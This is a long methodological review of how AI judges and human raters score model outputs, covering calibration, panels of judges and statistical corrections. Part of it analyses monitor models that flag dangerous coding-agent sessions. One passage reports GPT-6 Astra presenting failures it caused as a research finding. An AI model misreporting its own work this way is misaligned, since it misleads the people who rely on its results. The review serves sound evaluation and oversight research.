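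Unlike the models, the researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, even confident researchers who saw a gap of two points or more matched outsiders only 59% of the time on different questions, about the same as Fable 5's overall score, though on a different set of pairs. Only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals singly, which weakens the argument that extra reasoning is a model's equivalent of discussion. The results support the claim that these models, working alone, trail researchers who have discussed the proposals, but don't show that they trail a researcher working alone.

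### More items or more raters

Four researchers per question is about normal for this kind of work but may be too few. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested thousands of ways to divide a rating budget between items and raters. They built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, and generated ratings for two models, one of them worse by a known amount. It generally took more than ten raters per item to capture the range of human opinion reliably. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough, provided the split suited the purpose.

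An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model matches the majority does best with many items and a few raters for each. Testing whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion requires fewer items but many more raters for each, because an item with a 6-to-4 split can have the same majority label as one with a 10-to-0 split, and only a large number of ratings will reliably distinguish them.

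The split also depends on whether the same people rate everything. Take an evaluator who wants a model's average score. With *n* items and *k* ratings of each, the squared error of the average is, if a new person gives every rating:

σ²_items / n + (σ²_strictness + σ²_noise) / (n × k)

If the same *k* people rate every item, it is:

σ²_items / n + σ²_strictness / k + σ²_noise / (n × k)

In the second formula, adding items does nothing to reduce the error from strictness. With variances of 1 for items, 0.25 for strictness and 0.5 for noise, 1,000 ratings would give these typical errors, in scale points:

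| Split of 1,000 ratings | New person for every rating | Same people throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 100 items, 10 ratings each | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 20 items, 50 ratings each | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Studies give different advice on how many raters should score each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gives more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items. It rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset.

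The choice of measure also matters. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding ratings per item helped most when the measure was the average distance between a model's scores and people's, while adding items helped most when the measure was the number of items each model won. Even with 1,000 items, the distance measure required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, far more than the 1,000 ratings The Decoder reports. The requirement grows as the two models become more alike, so no single total suits every comparison.

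TASTE's labels record which of two proposals a researcher preferred, so more pairs would improve it most. But one researcher supplied 40% of the existing labels. If that person also supplied 40% of the new ones, the benchmark would measure their taste more precisely without becoming more representative of the field.

More raters also make it possible to distinguish a hard question from a poor rater. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the outcomes of 90 scientific questions, with a kappa of only 0.17. The paper concludes that no judge can be validated against "a reference that does not exist". However, the non-expert's agreement with each AI model was also no higher than 0.17, while every model agreed at least slightly better with the professional team. The labels may be too vague to apply consistently,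 or the non-expert may have misunderstood them. A second professional team would have helped to show which.

### Work graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI uses a different human standard, the requirements an employee would have to meet. It gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against those requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a new round in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

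Hong and colleagues do not mention a second grader in their October summary, or say whether the graders knew which model had done the work. This matters little for the finding that models fall short, because a second grader would have to reverse every missed requirement for a piece of work to pass, and some of the misses are plain mistakes by the models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

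A comparison between two models is more vulnerable. If one person grades both, that person's strictness largely cancels out, but an expectation that one model is better does not. Before relying on the 17-point gap, an evaluator would want scores from a second grader who did not know which model produced each output.

Epoch also defines the human level as 100%, whereas Baig and colleagues estimated what people achieve. If two Epoch graders would disagree about one requirement in ten, an employee's work that the first grader passed in full might get only 90% from the second. If a second person graded some employees' work, unlabelled and mixed in with the models', the results would show how far a score of 65% is below a real colleague's.

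## Severity scores for coding agents: calibration of a ten-point scale

A company that uses coding agents, AI models that write and run software, can have a judge model score every session and ask a person to review only the worst ones. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares 16 models as judges. Each model scored the severity of the agent's failure in the same 2,904 sessions, from 1 (no problem) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to the organisation using the agent).

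Each judge read the whole session and a rubric for one kind of failure, such as exposing passwords or deleting files without permission. Apollo Research's follow-up study, *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), includes a rubric for passwords and keys that describes all ten points. A key scores 3 if it is stored on a developer's own machine with proper access controls, 7 if many people in the organisation can see it, and 9 if it is public.

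Apollo Research used a scale instead of a yes/no verdict partly so that users could choose their own threshold. One company might review everything scored 7 or higher, and another everything scored 5 or higher. These thresholds work as intended only if the judge assigns scores as the rubric defines them.

### Calibration curves

To check a judge's calibration, an evaluator plots each session as a point, with its reference label on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis. They then average the judge's scores for each label and join the averages with a line, called the *calibration curve*. If the judge's average always equals the label, the curve runs along the diagonal.

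A judge can depart from the labels in three ways, shown here with invented scores from judges that can give half points:

| Reference label | Offset | Compression | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 or 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 or 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 or 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 7 or 9 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first judge's curve is parallel to the diagonal and one point above it. The second judge's curve is too flat, with a slope of 0.5, so mild failures score too high and serious ones too low. The third judge's curve lies on the diagonal, but the individual scores are one point above or below it. The *mean absolute error*, the average distance between score and label, is the same for all three, so readers need the plot to see which problem a judge has.

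Real judges usually combine all three. In the Apollo study, Claude models tended to give low scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash high ones, and some judges scored mild failures too high and serious ones too low. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in essay scoring. On the 1,000-point scale, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it.

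Labelling errors can flatten a judge's curve even when the judge is accurate. Some sessions labelled 9 deserve an 8, and an accurate judge gives them an 8, which lowers the curve at the top. Errors at the bottom of the scale raise it. This effect can be large. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), plotting one person's essay ratings against another's gave a slope of only 0.50. The judges' slopes, measured against a label that combined two people's ratings, ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The combined label is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge that used the scale as people did would have had a slope above 0.50. The judges did compress the scale, but by less than a comparison with a slope of 1 would suggest.

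The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. A judge can't give more than 10, so any error on a session labeled 10 must be an underestimate. Only 45 of Apollo's 2,904 sessions had that label, so the top of each curve is also the least certain part.

### Ranking and absolute accuracy

Apollo Research reports both the Spearman correlation and the mean absolute error, because they suit different uses. Someone who wants the 50 worst sessions needs only the right order, which the Spearman correlation measures. Someone who reviews every session above a fixed score needs the scores themselves to be right. In this invented example, a person reviews every session that scores 7 or more:

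| Session | Reference label | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Sessions for review | 4 and 5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | None | 4 and 5 |

Judges A and B rank the sessions perfectly, but Judge A sends the reviewer two sessions that should have stayed below the threshold, and Judge B sends no sessions. Judge C puts two sessions in the wrong order but selects the right ones for review. If the reviewer took the two highest-scoring sessions instead, all three judges would do equally well.

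In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared scores from 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings of AI-written work by people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant that the work was usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the set-up. Two of the judges ranked responses almost equally well, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

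A small average error in either direction is no guarantee either. One judge's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but they were bunched near the threshold, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses. Lyu and Thompson also tested how best to choose a judge, using half of the tasks to choose and the other half to check. Choosing the best ranker gave an acceptance rate that was wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average, and choosing the judge with the smallest average bias gave an error of 17.3. Choosing by the acceptance rate itself reduced the error to 5.8. (Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers.)

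A judge that ranks outputs well can also exaggerate the difference between two systems. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a person's, but the gap between two versions of the code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to show which of them was wrong.

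### Apollo's results

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single judge by ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.90 scale points. For comparison, if the labels were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a judge that always answered 5 would have an error of 2.5.

An average error of less than a point still allows some very large errors. Apollo Research gives two examples, chosen to show how judges differ:

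| Judge | Session with a label of 8 | Session with a label of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Scores for the first session range from 2 to 7, all below the label. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error but gave both sessions a 7, so a reviewer with a threshold of 7 would see both. With Opus 4.8's scores, the same reviewer would see neither, although Opus 4.8 was the best at ranking.

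Accuracy also depended on the kind of failure. Across the five kinds, a single judge's Spearman correlation varied by up to about 0.15 and its mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. A company that cares mainly about deleted files should therefore check a judge's results for deletions instead of relying on the overall figure.

The follow-up study shows why an evaluator should track both measures when changing a prompt. Apollo Research removed parts of the prompt one at a time and had three judges score 1,094 sessions. Removing the rubric raised the mean absolute error by 0.084 points, about twice what chance could explain, but changed the Spearman correlation by only 0.003. An evaluator who looked only at ranking would have thought the rubric was unnecessary. Removing the instruction to reason step by step in writing added 0.254 points to the error and lowered the correlation by 0.073.

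Apollo Research acknowledges that part of the rubric's effect is built into the test, because the same rubric helped produce the reference labels. But the result fits the purpose of the rubric's descriptions. Without them, a judge can often identify the worse of two failures, but it can't determine which one the evaluator would score as a 7.

When severity scores are in the right order but consistently too high or too low, human labels can correct them. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found in *Quantiles, Not Points* that such corrections reduced judges' errors but left their median Spearman correlation with human ratings at 0.494.

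### Asking the same judge again

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not bias. For example, a judge might give a session labelled 8 an average score of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 1/√9, or about 0.33, but the result is still about three points too low.

Apollo Research found that repeated runs barely reduced the mean absolute error for most judges. The largest models gained the least because their scores already varied little between runs. Using a different model for the second run was better in almost all cases. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about 0.05 over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between three different judges, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, depending on which quality they were scoring.

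Collecting more verdicts from the same judge on new items doesn't remove its bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared pairs of AI systems, including 23 pairs in which people clearly preferred one system. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts to reach the same preference as people in 22 of the 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to reach it in 16 of the 23 at any sample size tested.

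Averaging different judges can help because their biases may partly cancel. Apollo Research's best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered the error to 0.82, even though Apollo recommends against using that model on its own. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Apollo chose the best combinations using the same sessions it used to report their results.

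Averaging the scores from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the right review decision in one of the two example sessions. On the session labelled 2, the average is 3.7, so GPT-5.5's mistaken 7 no longer leads to a review. On the session labelled 8, all three scores were too low, so the average of 6 is still below the review threshold.

### The effective number of judges

How much averaging reduces random error depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Let *k* judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and let the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has the variance:

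(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the judges were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/k. The average of *n* independent judges therefore has a variance of σ²/n, and setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in 1965. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) applied the same idea to sources of information whose errors are related.

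The highest error correlation that Apollo Research found was 0.78, between two Claude models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came close, at 0.76. Three judges whose errors all had a correlation of 0.78 would be worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2 independent judges. Adding more such judges would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28. These high correlations between models from the same company help to explain why Apollo's best panels all mixed models from different companies.

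Using judges from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the three leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models tested, pairs from different companies had nearly the same average correlation (0.42) as pairs of Gemini models (0.40). These judges chose the better of two responses, whereas Apollo's gave scores, so an evaluator would have to measure the correlation on their own task.

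*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

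The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate, so it doesn't account for weaker judges making a panel more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to their six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

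Because it uses only correlations, the formula also ignores any offset the judges share. If three judges each score two points too low on average and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the formula counts them as three independent judges, but their average is still two points too low. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore divides a panel's squared error into a shared average offset, which averaging cannot remove, and variation from item to item. Shared offsets do occur. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 items. In the Apollo study, the Claude models and the larger GPT models tended to score at or below the labels, so averaging their scores cannot fully correct the offset.

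### Labels made by other models

The reference labels in the Apollo study also came from AI models. Several models produced each label in stages of scoring, review and correction, using information about the session that the judges did not have. Apollo Research adjusted this process until its staff agreed with the labels in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. This agreement is useful evidence that the labels are sensible, though the staff considered both a 7 and an 8 justifiable for the first example session.

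Apollo acknowledges that this makes the test circular. A judge does well by agreeing with the labelling models even when they are wrong, so any mistake it shares with them counts as a correct answer. The mean absolute error of 0.90 therefore measures the distance from a more elaborate model-based judgement. The distance from a group of human experts could be larger or smaller.

Some judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93, while no judge's correlation with the labels exceeded 0.90. If the errors of both judges and the labels were all independent, this would mean that the labels were the least accurate of the three. The two Claude models could instead share errors, which is plausible given how similar they are. These explanations could both be true, and wrong labels would also make the judges' errors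 look more correlated, because every accurate judge appears to make the same mistake when a label is wrong. Only another source of labels, such as independent human scores, could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does consensus among judges mean agreement with people?

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had the human scores to test this. Five judge models and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. For each quality, the researchers calculated the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people:

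| Quality | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% of the human level. Agreement among the judges alone would not have revealed this gap. On the task's requirements, which a rater can check, their agreement with people was 88% of the human level. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that consensus among judges is a better guide when the rubric has a checkable answer. But only one of their rubrics had such an answer, and it is debatable whether hallucinations belong among the subjective ones.

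It is essential here to compare one rater with one other rater. Comparing each judge with the average of all three people would have raised the judges' correlation on the task's requirements from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges would then have seemed to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but only because an average is less noisy than one person's scores.

The researchers also tested whether larger panels come closer to people. They used the average of two people as the target, and scored both the judges and the third person against it. They report the results as angles, which convert to these correlations:

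| Quality | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The last column comes from the formula for the effective number. Averaging *k* raters multiplies one rater's correlation with an outside target by √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)), where *r* is now the correlation between two raters' scores rather than between their errors. For the judges, this formula gives the five-judge figures to within 0.02.

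Mukherjee and colleagues go further than their data allow when they say that no panel of these judges, however large, would match even one person on the two subjective qualities. They assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, but under the averaging formula it shrinks more slowly. The formula puts an unlimited panel at 0.42 for linguistic acceptability, just below one person, and at 0.49 for hallucinations, slightly above. A fairer comparison is between panels of equal size. Five people would do much better than five judges on both qualities, and better than any number of similar judges, because averaging preserves something the judges have in common that people do not share.

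Correcting the judges' scale would not fix this. The judges' scores were only about 70–80% as spread out as people's, but stretching them to match the human distribution barely changed the angles.

A judge's scores can also agree poorly with human scores because the human scores are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with each other on the comprehensiveness of legal analyses much better than three human annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators' scores on the five-point criteria were within one point of each other at least 87% of the time, so the low alpha probably means that most analyses got similar scores. If a single annotator's rating has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and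 even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average.

Apollo's severity scores probably fall between these cases. The rubric describes each point by facts a judge can look for, such as who could see a password, but the judge must still decide how much harm would follow. Several engineers could score a few hundred of the sessions independently, without seeing any model's score, to show how closely the panels agree with people.

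## Freelance work graded by an AI judge: correcting scores with a human sample

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes an AI judge that decided whether a client would accept freelance work done by AI agents. The judge's acceptance rate matched the human rate for earlier models but was more than double it for two newer ones. The Center concluded that such a judge can track relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work AI can do.

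The work came from a benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, such as 3D models, floor plans and animated adverts. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each person spends about 11 minutes on each project, so testing one model takes about 137 hours of human work.

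The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But no agent succeeded on more than 2.5% of its projects in the original study, so an evaluator who rejected every project would have matched the majority even more often. The researchers rechecked all the work that evaluators had accepted, which can catch wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections.

### A judge tuned to one number

The judge was itself an AI agent, which opened the AI's files and the professional's in real applications and inspected them. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much of the work of four earlier models as people had. They then applied the same judge to two models it had never seen:

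| Source of the work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The match on the earlier models is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because the researchers tuned it to produce that match. According to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, people accepted between 2.50% and 4.17% of each earlier model's work, or 32 of 960 jobs in total. A judge that accepted 16 of those 32 jobs and 16 jobs that people rejected would also have a 3.3% acceptance rate, even though it missed half of the good work.

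The totals are enough to show that the judge wrongly accepted a larger share of rejected jobs from GPT-5.5 than from the earlier models. It accepted about 29 jobs from the earlier models, so even if all of those were mistakes, it wrongly accepted only 3.1% of the 928 jobs that people had rejected. It accepted 43 jobs from GPT-5.5, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong. Those 28 are 12.4% of the 225 jobs that people rejected, about four times the highest possible rate for the earlier models.

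The judge's ranking of the models was more reliable, and had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. But its grades greatly overstated how much the models had improved. Opus 4.8's acceptance rate was 2.5 times that of the earlier models when people graded the work, and about six times when the judge did.

### Why the judge failed

The Center for AI Safety argues that checking this work takes the same skills as doing it, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI agents it grades. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. A judge that cannot reliably operate 3D software would miss the mismatch.

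The explanation is plausible, but the judge had the same weakness when it graded the earlier models. The weakness may have mattered less then because agents failed in more obvious ways. In the original study, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, and a judge can spot many such problems without specialist skills. As obvious failures become rarer, the judge will miss a larger share of the bad work. Comparing the judge's errors on projects that do and don't need specialist software would test this.

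The newer models' revision process may also have contributed. The researchers had added an AI critic that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Revising this way may make work more likely to get high scores from AI reviewers in general, including the judge, whether or not a client would like it.

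### Correcting a yes-or-no rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its acceptance rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable jobs that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable jobs that it rejects. The observed rate combines correct and wrong acceptances:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

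Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's J, the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing a judge.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 accepts 300 of 1,000 jobs. The true rate depends heavily on its specificity:

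| | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.55 |
| True rate | 29% | 9% |
| Good jobs accepted | 229 | 73 |
| Bad jobs accepted | 71 | 227 |

If specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.75 on a new model and nobody notices, the evaluator will report 29% when the truth is 9%.

Specificity matters most when good work is rare, but it is hard to measure precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The AI classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It would call about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower than that. The correction would change an observed rate of 10% to 8%. But the specificity estimate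 comes from only 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

Correcting the AI judge's scores with its error rates on the earlier models would not have fixed its overestimate for GPT-5.5. The judge's rate and the human rate were both about 3.3% on those models, so the correction would leave a rate of 3.3% unchanged. It divides any other rate's distance from 3.3% by J, which cannot exceed 1, so it would not bring that rate closer to 3.3%. The judge's 17.9% for GPT-5.5 would therefore have stayed about the same or risen, while the human rate was 6.25%.

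Even a valid correction may give a less precise estimate than having people grade a random sample without the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the evaluator in the example estimated these from 100 good and 100 bad jobs and ran the judge on 2,000 others, the corrected rate would be 29% ± 7 points. If people graded 200 random jobs instead, the margin would be ± 6 points.

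According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both to improve on human labels alone when the true rate is 50%. It needs about 0.95 at GPT-5.5's rate of 6.25%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on user votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the threshold, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

### Correcting a mean score

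For numeric scores, the evaluator can have people score a random sample of the outputs and add the average gap between the human and judge scores to the judge's overall mean. This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 outputs a mean score of 6.8. On a random 100 of them, the human scores are 1.1 points lower on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected mean is 6.8 − 1.1 = 5.7. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% margin is:

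1.96 × √(1.5² / 100 + 2² / 2,000) = 0.31

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 human scores, so running the judge on more outputs would hardly help.

The judge is useful here only if the gap varies less than the human scores do. If the human scores also have a standard deviation of 2, their average alone would have a margin of 0.39, and it would take about 160 human scores instead of 100 to match the corrected mean's precision. If their standard deviation is 1.2, their average alone would have a margin of 0.24, making it more precise than the corrected mean.

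The freelance judge fails this test. Prediction-powered inference also works for yes-or-no verdicts, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. People and the judge disagreed on at least 28 of GPT-5.5's 240 jobs, so the difference between their verdicts has a variance of at least 0.103, compared with 0.059 for the human verdicts. The corrected acceptance rate would need at least 75% more human labels to be as precise as the rate from human verdicts alone. This result supports the Center's conclusion more directly than the Center's own explanation does, because it holds whatever caused the judge's errors.

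A refinement called PPI++ avoids making the estimate worse in this way. It weights the judge's scores by how informative they are, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human average (Fiedler 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). For GPT-5.5, even under the most favourable assumptions about the judge, PPI++ would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 30%.

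### The sample must match the scores

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so they cannot remove the human labelers' errors. The sample used to correct a mean score must be random. If people score only the outputs that the judge marked down, the average gap between their scores and the judge's will describe those outputs and not the rest.

Above all, the sample should come from the same model and the same tasks as the scores. If it doesn't, the two corrections can give different results. For example, suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and half the jobs in a labelled sample from an older model are good. The judge accepts 45% of the sample and people accept 50%, a gap of +5 points. If the judge then accepts 30% of a new model's work, adding the gap gives 35%, while the sensitivity and specificity formula gives the true rate of 29%.

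Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They recommend the sensitivity and specificity formula because it remains valid when the share of good work changes. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they did not in the freelance test. A fresh random sample from the new model accounts for changes in both the share of good work and the judge's error rates.

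An evaluator who wants to reuse an old correction can check it on a few of the new model's outputs. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether the corrected scores still differ from the reference labels on average. If they do, the evaluator should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score. They calibrated a judge on one AI system and tested the correction on four others. It worked for three but failed on the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful and whose corrected score was 0.31 too high. Their reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can work but not how well the corrected scores match human opinion.

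For GPT-5.5, people would have needed to grade about 60 of the 240 jobs to have an 80% chance of discovering that the judge's rate was wrong. That would take about 34 hours, instead of 137 for all 240. The smaller sample would not replace the full human test, because its estimate of the human acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as the rate itself.

A check that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. In the example with the mean score, a check using 100 labelled outputs would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 points, but would often miss a shift of 0.2. If two models differ by only 0.2 points, the comparison could still be wrong even if the scores pass the check.

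### Comparing two models

Sharing one calibration set between two models halves the cost of labelling, but it can make a comparison much worse. Fiedler had AI judges mark two small models' answers to biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

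| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error more than twice as large. When both models have the same assumed sensitivity and specificity, the correction divides the raw difference by J. Fiedler's figures match the J for Qwen's answers, 0.382, since −12.7 / 0.382 is about −33. Because J is positive for any judge that does better than chance, a shared correction can only make the difference look larger and can never reverse a wrong ranking.

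Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. J was only 0.094 on Gemma's answers, meaning the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so a value this small magnifies sampling error. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its margin of error. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, when the two models were almost exactly equal.

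### When the judge changes

An evaluator may also replace the judge, or the company that runs it may update it without notice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether newer or larger judges are more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets with reference labels.

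The only upgrade that clearly helped was moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and by a smaller amount on Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%). No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before, though the tests could have missed small improvements.

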